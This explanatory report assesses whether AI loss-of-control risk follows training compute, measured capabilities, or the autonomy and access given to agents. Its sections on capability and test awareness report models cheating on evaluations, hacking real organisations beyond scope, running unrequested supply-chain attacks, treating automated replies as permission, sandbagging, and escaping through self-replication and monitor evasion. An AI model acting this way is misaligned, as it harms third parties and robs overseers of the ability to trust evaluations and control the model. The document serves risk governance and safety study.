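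This argument is stronger than the usual case for thresholds because it doesn't require compute to rank models correctly, only that no run below the cap can produce a system capable of strict loss of control. But a cap adopted now would leave existing models in service, including those behind the incidents of 2026. Had governments adopted it in August 2025, it would very probably have stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from training most of those models, although neither company publishes the figures needed to confirm this. The argument also assumes that training with 10²⁴ FLOP will continue to produce roughly the same capabilities as it does today. Scher and colleagues know that it won't, and pair the cap with restrictions on research into better algorithms.

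### Scale and behaviour

Training compute is at best evidence of a model's capabilities and a poor guide to its tendencies. Developers pre-train a model on text, then fine-tune it, for example to follow instructions or match human preferences. Fine-tuning strongly affects behaviour, yet it has typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Two developers could therefore report nearly the same total compute for models with very different tendencies.

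The email scripts that an OpenAI agent wrote in the autumn of 2026 may be an example of risk that does not follow the scale of training. OpenAI suspects that the cause was its training against prompt injection, which was a safety measure. If so, the FLOP total would not have revealed the problem.

Scale still affects how much damage a wrong goal can do, since a more capable model can pursue it further. For strict loss of control, plausibly only the most capable systems matter. For deviations, the mildest degree of loss of control, training compute is of little help in judging risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent a police department an invented witness account, is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

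### When the larger model is not the more capable one

Compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the inputs to AI development, often from indirect evidence. OpenAI had previously multiplied training compute by about 100 with each whole-numbered generation. If it had done so again, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

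The explanation is post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Developers then found ways to teach models to reason at length, which made extra post-training unusually productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. These figures are rough, but GPT-5 did outperform GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, which agents rely on.

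GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the larger runs and did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

The change also makes the post-training allowance in MIRI's draft look generous. A developer could pre-train a model with just under 10²⁴ FLOP, then post-train it in a separate run with almost 10²³ FLOP. By Epoch AI's ratio, the result might perform like a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using the older methods. The inspectors could refuse the technique, but then their judgement would be limiting the model rather than the cap.

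Epoch AI expected the old pattern to return, with GPT-6 probably needing more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public estimate of training compute for it or any other closed frontier model from that year, so outsiders cannot check the forecast. An international authority would have to get the numbers from developers or infer them from chip use.

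### How fast a fixed number loses its meaning

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then in log 10 / log *r* years, 10²⁴ FLOP will be enough to reach a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. The same formula can be used to estimate how the capability reachable under MIRI's cap has changed since August 2025, the date of the models on which Scher and colleagues based the cap.

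| Yearly gain (*r*) | Basis | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP buys what 10²⁵ buys today | What 10²⁴ FLOP in October 2026 is worth in FLOP of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, data for 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | A middle value between the published estimates | 1.3 | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | MIRI researcher's lower figure, data for 2023–2025 | 0.8 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 60 | The same researcher's upper figure | 0.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

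Even at the slowest rate, a training run at the cap would now roughly match DeepSeek-V3, one of the models the cap was set just low enough to exclude. At the fastest rate, it would match a run above California's threshold. The last column assumes that each rate continued after its data ended, which nobody has shown.

The slowest rate is also the best established. Scher and colleagues rely on it, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a similar estimate of a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Both estimates concern the long period in which pre-training dominated. The higher figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes post-training and fits a line through the models that used the least training compute for their level of ability. The result measures how quickly the compute needed to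 match an existing level of ability falls, and does not forecast progress at the frontier.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called the figure an overestimate. The commenter argued that developers increasingly tune models to the standard tests, that test questions leak into training data, and that later models have more reasoning training. The author replied that reasoning training is itself progress, but accepted that heavier use of compute when the models run might distort the comparison.

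According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

Averages also hide sudden jumps in progress. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with cutting the required compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the average rate. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and finds that some innovations help only in large runs. This favours a cap, since researchers confined to small runs might find fewer improvements, but the cap would have to cover experiments too. Press reports summarised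 in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggest that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, and a threshold that counts only the final run of each model would not cover them.

### Four ways under a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that could keep a capable model below a compute threshold without better algorithms. All four are ordinary engineering practices, and developers may go from saving compute to evading the threshold without meaning to.

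A developer could train a model to just below the compute threshold and then fine-tune it on more general data, so that only the total exceeds the threshold. Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether the extra compute counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it once it passes 15 per cent of the original training compute. They base this figure on the smallest improvement they consider statistically detectable, a 2 per cent cut in loss, which takes 14.4 per cent more compute under the scaling law. They would exempt developers who add less, partly because Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

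The 15 per cent rule is out of date. It relies on a scaling law for ordinary pre-training, but by Epoch AI's figures, newer reasoning techniques replaced a tenfold increase in pre-training at about 1 per cent of its cost. The rule would exempt the method that made GPT-5 possible.

A new model can learn from the outputs of an older one, which researchers call distillation, or a new agent can practise with a trained agent as its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such methods need as little as about a tenth of the compute of training from scratch. A developer could therefore train a teacher above the threshold, keep it in-house, and sell only a student that falls below it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose either extending the duties to any model whose teacher crossed the threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for models trained this way. Both remedies depend on authorities knowing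 about the teacher. This is a practical concern, because unreleased models did much of the damage in 2026.

Developers can also use model expansion, which adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, with published reductions in training compute ranging from 20 to 76 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering a 10²⁶ threshold to between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ for models built this way.

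A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP to answer a request, but its operator can let it reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using up to a thousand times more compute per request can have the same effect as about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which the gains usually level off. In mathematics and coding, the gains continue for longer, and 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a thousand to ten thousand times more training compute.

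### Moving compute from training to use

Better counting can bring ordinary fine-tuning and expansion back within the scope of a compute threshold. Extra inference is harder to cover because it happens after training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that it could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. His rule of thumb is that effective compute equals pre-training compute plus 0.7 times the increase in inference, all measured in orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference then scores 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which is close to a 10²⁷ model, but the law would still treat it as a 10²⁴ one.

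The main obstacle is that many techniques stop improving results after a certain amount of inference. Ord expects developers to raise that limit. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord thinks OpenAI's "deep research" tool may already outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP without having crossed that threshold itself.

Extra inference helps most when a computer can check the answer and the task has many steps. Finding and exploiting software weaknesses meets both conditions, so the skills that mattered at Hugging Face are probably among those that a training threshold measures worst.

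Ord also sees a benefit in heavy inference. If each request takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many tasks at once, so the first very capable systems would be fewer, slower or more expensive. Heavy inference therefore makes limits on training less effective, but operators still depend on hardware, which rules on chips and data centres could address.

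A threshold could include inference, and Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting any excess inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. Ord argues that training thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, whereas this one would depend on how people use the model, so the same weights could fall below it at one time and above it at another. He instead suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to benefit from heavy inference. This would still classify the model itself, but the boundary would be less clear. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that their proposal would be difficult to enforce in mathematics and coding, where regulators would have to monitor hundreds of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP.

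Developers can also use inference during training. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. The program searched many moves ahead, and DeepMind trained the next version to reproduce the search's results without searching, then repeated the cycle. Ord thinks similar cycles might lead to explosive growth in the abilities of language models. A rule that counts only the final pre-training run would miss most of the compute used in these cycles, but a broader count could include it.

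### Can better rules repair the threshold?

The AI Act's threshold already uses a broader count, covering computation spent on improving a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model writes). This handles ordinary fine-tuning and most model expansion, and it should capture at least part of an AlphaGo-style cycle, but it does not capture inference after deployment. It is also unclear how far back the count should go. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model should include the compute that went into the larger model that wrote its training data. Excluding that compute would still let developers use distillation to stay under the threshold, while including it could give a frontier-sized total to almost any model trained partly on another model's text.

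Regulators can also lower the threshold as methods improve. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, argue for revising it as often as every couple of months. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's governing council approved it.

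A cap on training compute can't be lowered indefinitely to offset efficiency gains. To keep limiting the same capabilities, a cap of 10²⁴ operations has to fall to 10²² after about 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after about 1.7 years if it improves sixteenfold. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in roughly a week. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that a treaty monitoring them would be undesirable. They propose slowing the research that improves efficiency.

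The most modest reply is to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as a filter, and Scholefield and colleagues build their treaty on that idea. A filter can tolerate more error than a ban, because a harmless model above the threshold is audited rather than banned. Regulators can therefore set the threshold low. A dangerous model below it still gets no audit, though, and the audits have to be able to recognise the danger.

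Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities or by a Commission decision, so the FLOP threshold is formally only one route. In practice, he argues, officials need the threshold to know where to look, and it works because a handful of rich companies train the largest models. If progress moves to methods that need less pre-training, more developers could reach the frontier, and the threshold would no longer help officials find it. This is a good reason to require developers to report capabilities and incidents as well, but not yet a reason to drop the threshold, since the companies with the most compute still produce most of the leading models.

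### Ranking systems and setting a ceiling

Training compute probably ranks models by risk in roughly the right order over a very wide range, since a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can usually do far more than one trained with 10²¹. It is not a reliable way to rank the few dozen models that would most concern the parties to an agreement. GPT-5 probably used less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, and two OpenAI models of similar scale received very different training. An authority that scrutinized each model in proportion to its FLOP would focus its inspections on the wrong models.

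A ceiling can work without that precision, but only if it is an actual prohibition. The EU and California thresholds don't limit training compute, because a developer that meets its duties may exceed them by any amount. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP could plausibly prevent the strict form of loss of control for a time, provided that existing models are not already close to it. The ban could not prevent deviations, which models now in use produce regularly.

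How long such a ban would hold depends largely on things it does not count, above all better methods and heavier inference, which can make models more capable without more training compute. Delay would also loosen the cap. At the slowest estimated rate of improvement in methods, if governments spent two years negotiating over MIRI's number, the cap would be about nine times looser in effect by the time they signed it.

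## Does the risk follow the capabilities of released models?

Training compute only approximates a model's abilities, but testers can measure them directly once the model exists. Companies and lawmakers have begun to base duties on the test results, usually through capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. An agreement could likewise require tests before each release and set conditions for any model that reaches a threshold.

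### Abilities that would help a system escape

To escape its operators' control, a system would have to work for a long time without help, because an escape takes many steps and nobody would correct its mistakes. It would probably also need to break into computer systems, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. If it could copy its own weights to other machines and run there, which researchers call self-replication, switching off the original would no longer stop it. Being able to recognise tests would help it pass inspection before it escaped. A model that can do AI research could speed up the arrival of more capable models, including ones whose goals nobody has checked.

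Company policies cover only some of these abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve AI companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some policies also cover self-replication, or models that deceive their own developers, but only those of Naver and xAI list loss of control by that name. Many of the thresholds therefore measure how much a model would help a malicious person rather than what it could do on its own. Companies have since revised some of these policies, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

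OpenAI defines two capability levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind looks for the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm, and has separate levels for misalignment. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and allows them to include propensities too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds.

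### Three scores for one model

The best-known measure of long autonomous work is METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). Task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

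METR uses the result to judge whether a model could automate AI research or replicate without permission. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and considered the model a low-risk step up from its predecessors.

The method did not give a reliable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It normally scores cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Scoring the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the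 most informative long tasks then had no data left.

If a treaty set its threshold at 40 hours, one working week, Sol would fall below it under METR's standard scoring and above it under either alternative. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. An authority in the same position would also rely on judgement and the developer's figures.

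Cheating makes capability harder to measure, but it is also evidence about propensity. METR concentrated on capability because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in July 2026 that it had also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI has also found that the measured ability of agents changes when testers let them use more compute, so a capability threshold means little without a fixed compute budget.

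### Replication and intrusion

RepliBench, AISI's 2025 test of self-replication, divides the task into obtaining money and computing power, copying out the weights, starting up on new machines and staying there. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. Such partial success can make replication look closer than it is. If five steps each worked half the time, independently of one another, the whole chain would work about 3 per cent of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

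The evidence on intrusion is newer. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break through from a starting point. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts and was the second model to complete the range, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

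AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

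Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that the range had no human defenders, and that an error in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also thinks bigger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve on these results. The lack of defenders is probably the most important limitation for loss of control, since an agent trying to escape from a developer would have to get past the developer's monitoring. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

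GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy also shows how a threshold can be too high. A rule covering only models that solve Zero Energy would have exempted Sol, which had already helped break into a real company, Hugging Face. Sol had help from other agents in that attack, and tests of a single model leave out such help.

Published tests also become outdated quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that test material had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. A treaty that named particular tests would need a body able to replace them within months.

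### A more capable model can behave better and worse

During AISI's own testing in July 2026, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 actions aimed at compromising real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI's researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so the count overstates the number of separate decisions the models made.

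AISI studied the same kind of behaviour in a simulation and published the results in September. It gave the models a security test with a defined scope and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. The simulated software was outside the scope, and nobody had asked for such an attack. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

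Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission.

OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, according to OpenAI, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. The table adds a result from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, the security firm that also tested models with Anthropic.

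| Measurement | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success in long hacking scenarios | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy range solved | AISI | Never | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Went beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Completed an unrequested attack in simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra is well ahead in the first two rows, which measure capability. The last two rows measure whether a model keeps to its task, and they contradict each other. This may be partly because AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it rises with skill as well as willingness. But AISI also says that Astra carried out several kinds of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate than the older models, so skill may not be the whole explanation.

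The situations differed too. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for another way, much as impossible tasks did with the agents at Hugging Face. A model may follow its instructions in 54,000 ordinary tasks and abandon them when it gets stuck, so an assessor also has to test what it does when stuck. AISI considers past incidents a useful source of such tests, but says that finding new kinds of failure is still an unsolved problem.

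### A score that combines motive, capability and evasion

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tries to measure capability and propensity together. It borrows from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. It divides loss of control into misaligned motive (*M*), harm-enabling capability (*C*) and monitoring evasion (*E*), which together have 13 aspects. The motives include self-preservation and power-seeking. The capabilities are autonomy, hacking, and knowledge and skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evasion includes recognising the situation, hiding abilities and sabotaging the monitor.

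Huang and colleagues measured the 13 aspects with 29 tasks, scored each from 0 to 1, averaged the scores within each factor and multiplied the three averages:

LoC score = *M* × *C* × *E*

Multiplying the three factors assumes that loss of control requires all of them. It also gives a simple argument for limiting capability. Since *M* and *E* cannot exceed 1, the score can never be higher than *C*, however bad the model's motives. But a very capable model still scores close to zero if *M* or *E* is close to zero.

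They tested 13 models from eight companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several Chinese models. The models had similar scores for weapons-related knowledge, from 0.58 to 0.74. Scores for autonomy and hacking varied much more, because these require a model to plan over many steps, adapt and act reliably. Qwen3-14B, a small older model, had comparable hazardous knowledge but did far worse at acting on its own. Irregular's results for Sol and Astra fit this pattern. The two models were close on single hacking tasks (94 against 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, for example) but far apart on long scenarios. A threshold based on tests of dangerous knowledge would therefore miss most of the difference between current models.

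Capability did not determine the overall ranking, however. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure in simulated scenarios, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its greater tendency to evade monitoring. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen models with and without extended reasoning, they found that reasoning improved capability and raised the misaligned-motive scores by 18 to 33 per cent.

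To test whether the score predicts failures, the team ran the models through 400 simulated cases in 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and the monitor, an older OpenAI model, missed it. Across the 13 models, the score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the team compared individual scenarios.

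The result is promising, but it is weaker evidence about real loss of control than the correlation suggests. Some scenarios instructed the agent to do something harmful and hide it, so a failure may show obedience as much as a goal of the model's own. The scenarios also use the same aspects as the component tests, so some correlation is likely. All 13 models predate those in the July incidents, and nobody has yet reported whether the score would have singled out the models that broke into Hugging Face.

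### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is now common. Huang and colleagues found that models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, which included identifying whether they were in training, testing or use and finding the monitoring program among their files. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

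Test results can understate or overstate the risk when a model suspects it is being tested. The model might behave well because it suspects that somebody is watching, or attack a target because it believes the target is fake. AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply-chain simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests of Astra can show.

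Before Astra's release, METR wrote that it found Sol's cheating and concealment mildly reassuring, because they were easy to see and OpenAI had detected and reported them. It added that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Either better alignment or better concealment could explain OpenAI's good results for Astra. METR thinks that distinguishing the two requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a conventional pre-release test does not provide.

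This is less of a problem for tests of capability, because a model can spoil one only by deliberately underperforming. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it averaged only 0.18 in the work of Huang and colleagues. A model that solves Zero Energy is able to solve it, whatever it believed about the network. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have sandbagged, or a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold may not have tried hard to bring out the model's abilities.

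### The case for capability, and the problem of timing

Capability is a better object to regulate than training compute, partly because it is closer to the risk. An agent can't break into a network without the ability to do so, however much compute went into its training. Capability tests are also better indicators of what a model can do, according to Toh and Jain (2026). In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, they rank dangerous-capability tests above general benchmarks, and both above training compute, although the better indicators cost more. They would keep compute as a floor, so that a large enough training run always puts a model in the stricter tiers.

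Outsiders can also test capability themselves. AISI and Irregular used different tasks and both placed Astra far above Sol. Running such a test takes little work compared with inspecting a data centre, but building the test can take a lot. AISI worked on Zero Energy for five months.

Access is harder to obtain. METR had a version of Sol with fewer restrictions and could read its raw reasoning, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the evaluation should not count as robust formal oversight. An agreement based on capability would have to give testers the right to use the model without its safeguards and to publish their findings.

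A cap on capability would probably limit the strict form of loss of control if governments knew where to set it and could apply it in time. They can measure a capability only after training has produced it, which is why Scher and colleagues settled for a cap on compute. Most existing capability thresholds, like the EU's compute threshold, let a developer exceed them once it has added safeguards. According to Socket, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra described outside tests in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI released Astra with its filters on, though it later withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

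Tying the assessment to release makes the delay worse, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but a capability assessment doesn't have to wait for release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet its strengthened security controls. It began releasing the model almost four weeks later. An agreement could likewise require tests at set points during training and before a developer's own staff start using a model.

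Release remains the right trigger for models whose weights a developer intends to publish, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars or less, so testing the original is a poor guide to how modified copies will behave. Assessors would have to judge such a model by what it can do without safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held and a developer published the weights of a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities, anyone could download it from some point between January and April 2027.

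## Does the risk follow the autonomy and access given to agents?

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers supply every tool it needs. In ordinary use, the model can do only what its tools, accounts and permissions allow, and its deployers choose these. An agreement could attach duties to that choice.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues propose a framework built on three things outside the model. Deployment context is what people use a system for and the setting in which they use it. A system that transcribes archive documents for an army and one that helps it select targets share a setting, but only the second is high-stakes. Affordances are the resources through which an agent can act, such as an internet connection, an email account or a machine on which to run code. Permissions are what the agent is authorised to do with those resources.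 For example, an agent may be able to open a social media site and have permission to read posts but not to publish them.

Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes when a malfunction there would probably do severe harm, and when complexity and lack of time would let the harm spread. Their examples include critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. For all other uses, deployers would check whether the task needs each affordance, work out what else the affordance makes possible, and cut permissions to the minimum. This last step is the principle of least privilege from computer security. Deployers would repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changed.

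The framework leaves out capability and propensity because researchers have not agreed which ones matter or at what level. The EU's Code of Practice and the International AI Safety Report list different capabilities as relevant to loss of control. Both include autonomous replication, but researchers still dispute whether a system must be able to copy itself to become a threat. No one has established how much risk several moderate abilities pose together. Tests from 2026 measure hacking much better than earlier ones, but they don't show at what score loss of control becomes likely.

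Stix and colleagues concede that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be ideal. They argue for focusing on access because officials can act on it now, but that does not show that access is more closely tied to the risk.

### One model with three kinds of access

Suppose a company uses the same model in three ways.

A model used as a chat assistant returns only text. If it gives false or harmful advice, the damage occurs only when somebody acts on that advice. The user can stop it by ignoring the advice or closing the window.

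A model used as a coding agent with read access can open a company's files and suggest changes, but cannot save them. It could propose code with a hidden weakness, or repeat a password it found in a file. The programmer who reviews the suggestion can reject the code, and nothing keeps running after the company closes the session.

In the third case, the agent has login credentials, an internet connection and the right to start jobs, which are programs that keep running on the company's servers. It could delete data, send data out, use the credentials on other systems, or start further agents that keep running after its session ends. Nobody has to approve its actions before they take effect. The company's security staff can revoke the credentials and end the jobs if they notice in time, and the cloud provider can suspend the account. Once the agent has entered somebody else's systems, the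 owners of those systems have to act too, as Hugging Face did in July.

The model is equally capable in all three cases. Its access determines how much harm a failure can do, how quickly it can do it, and how many people it takes to stop it. Capability still matters in the third case, because a weak model might delete a database by mistake but would be unlikely to break into a second company.

### How people measure autonomy

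Engineers have graded automation for decades, starting with a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user:

1. The user is an operator, who directs every action.
2. The user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point.
3. The user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it leads the work.
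4. The user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it fails, meets a high-risk step or needs consent.
5. The user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off switch but has no other way to intervene.

The coding agent Devin is an example of the fourth level, and The AI Scientist, an automated research system, of the fifth. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to help companies sort the agents they build by risk, with stricter governance at higher levels.

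Other scales measure different things, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares several. At level 4 of a scale based on human oversight, the AI acts and then informs a person, while at level 4 of a scale based on METR's task evaluations, it completes tasks that take a day. A model could meet either description without meeting the other, so a treaty that imposed duties "from level 4" would have to specify the scale. The paper also proposes scoring agents by inspecting their code for features that affect their impact and the oversight they are under. An inspector would need the code but would not have to run the agent.

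Developers can also observe how much autonomy their customers allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Half of Claude Code's stretches of uninterrupted work lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and choice of tasks mattered as well as the models' abilities. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new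 users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

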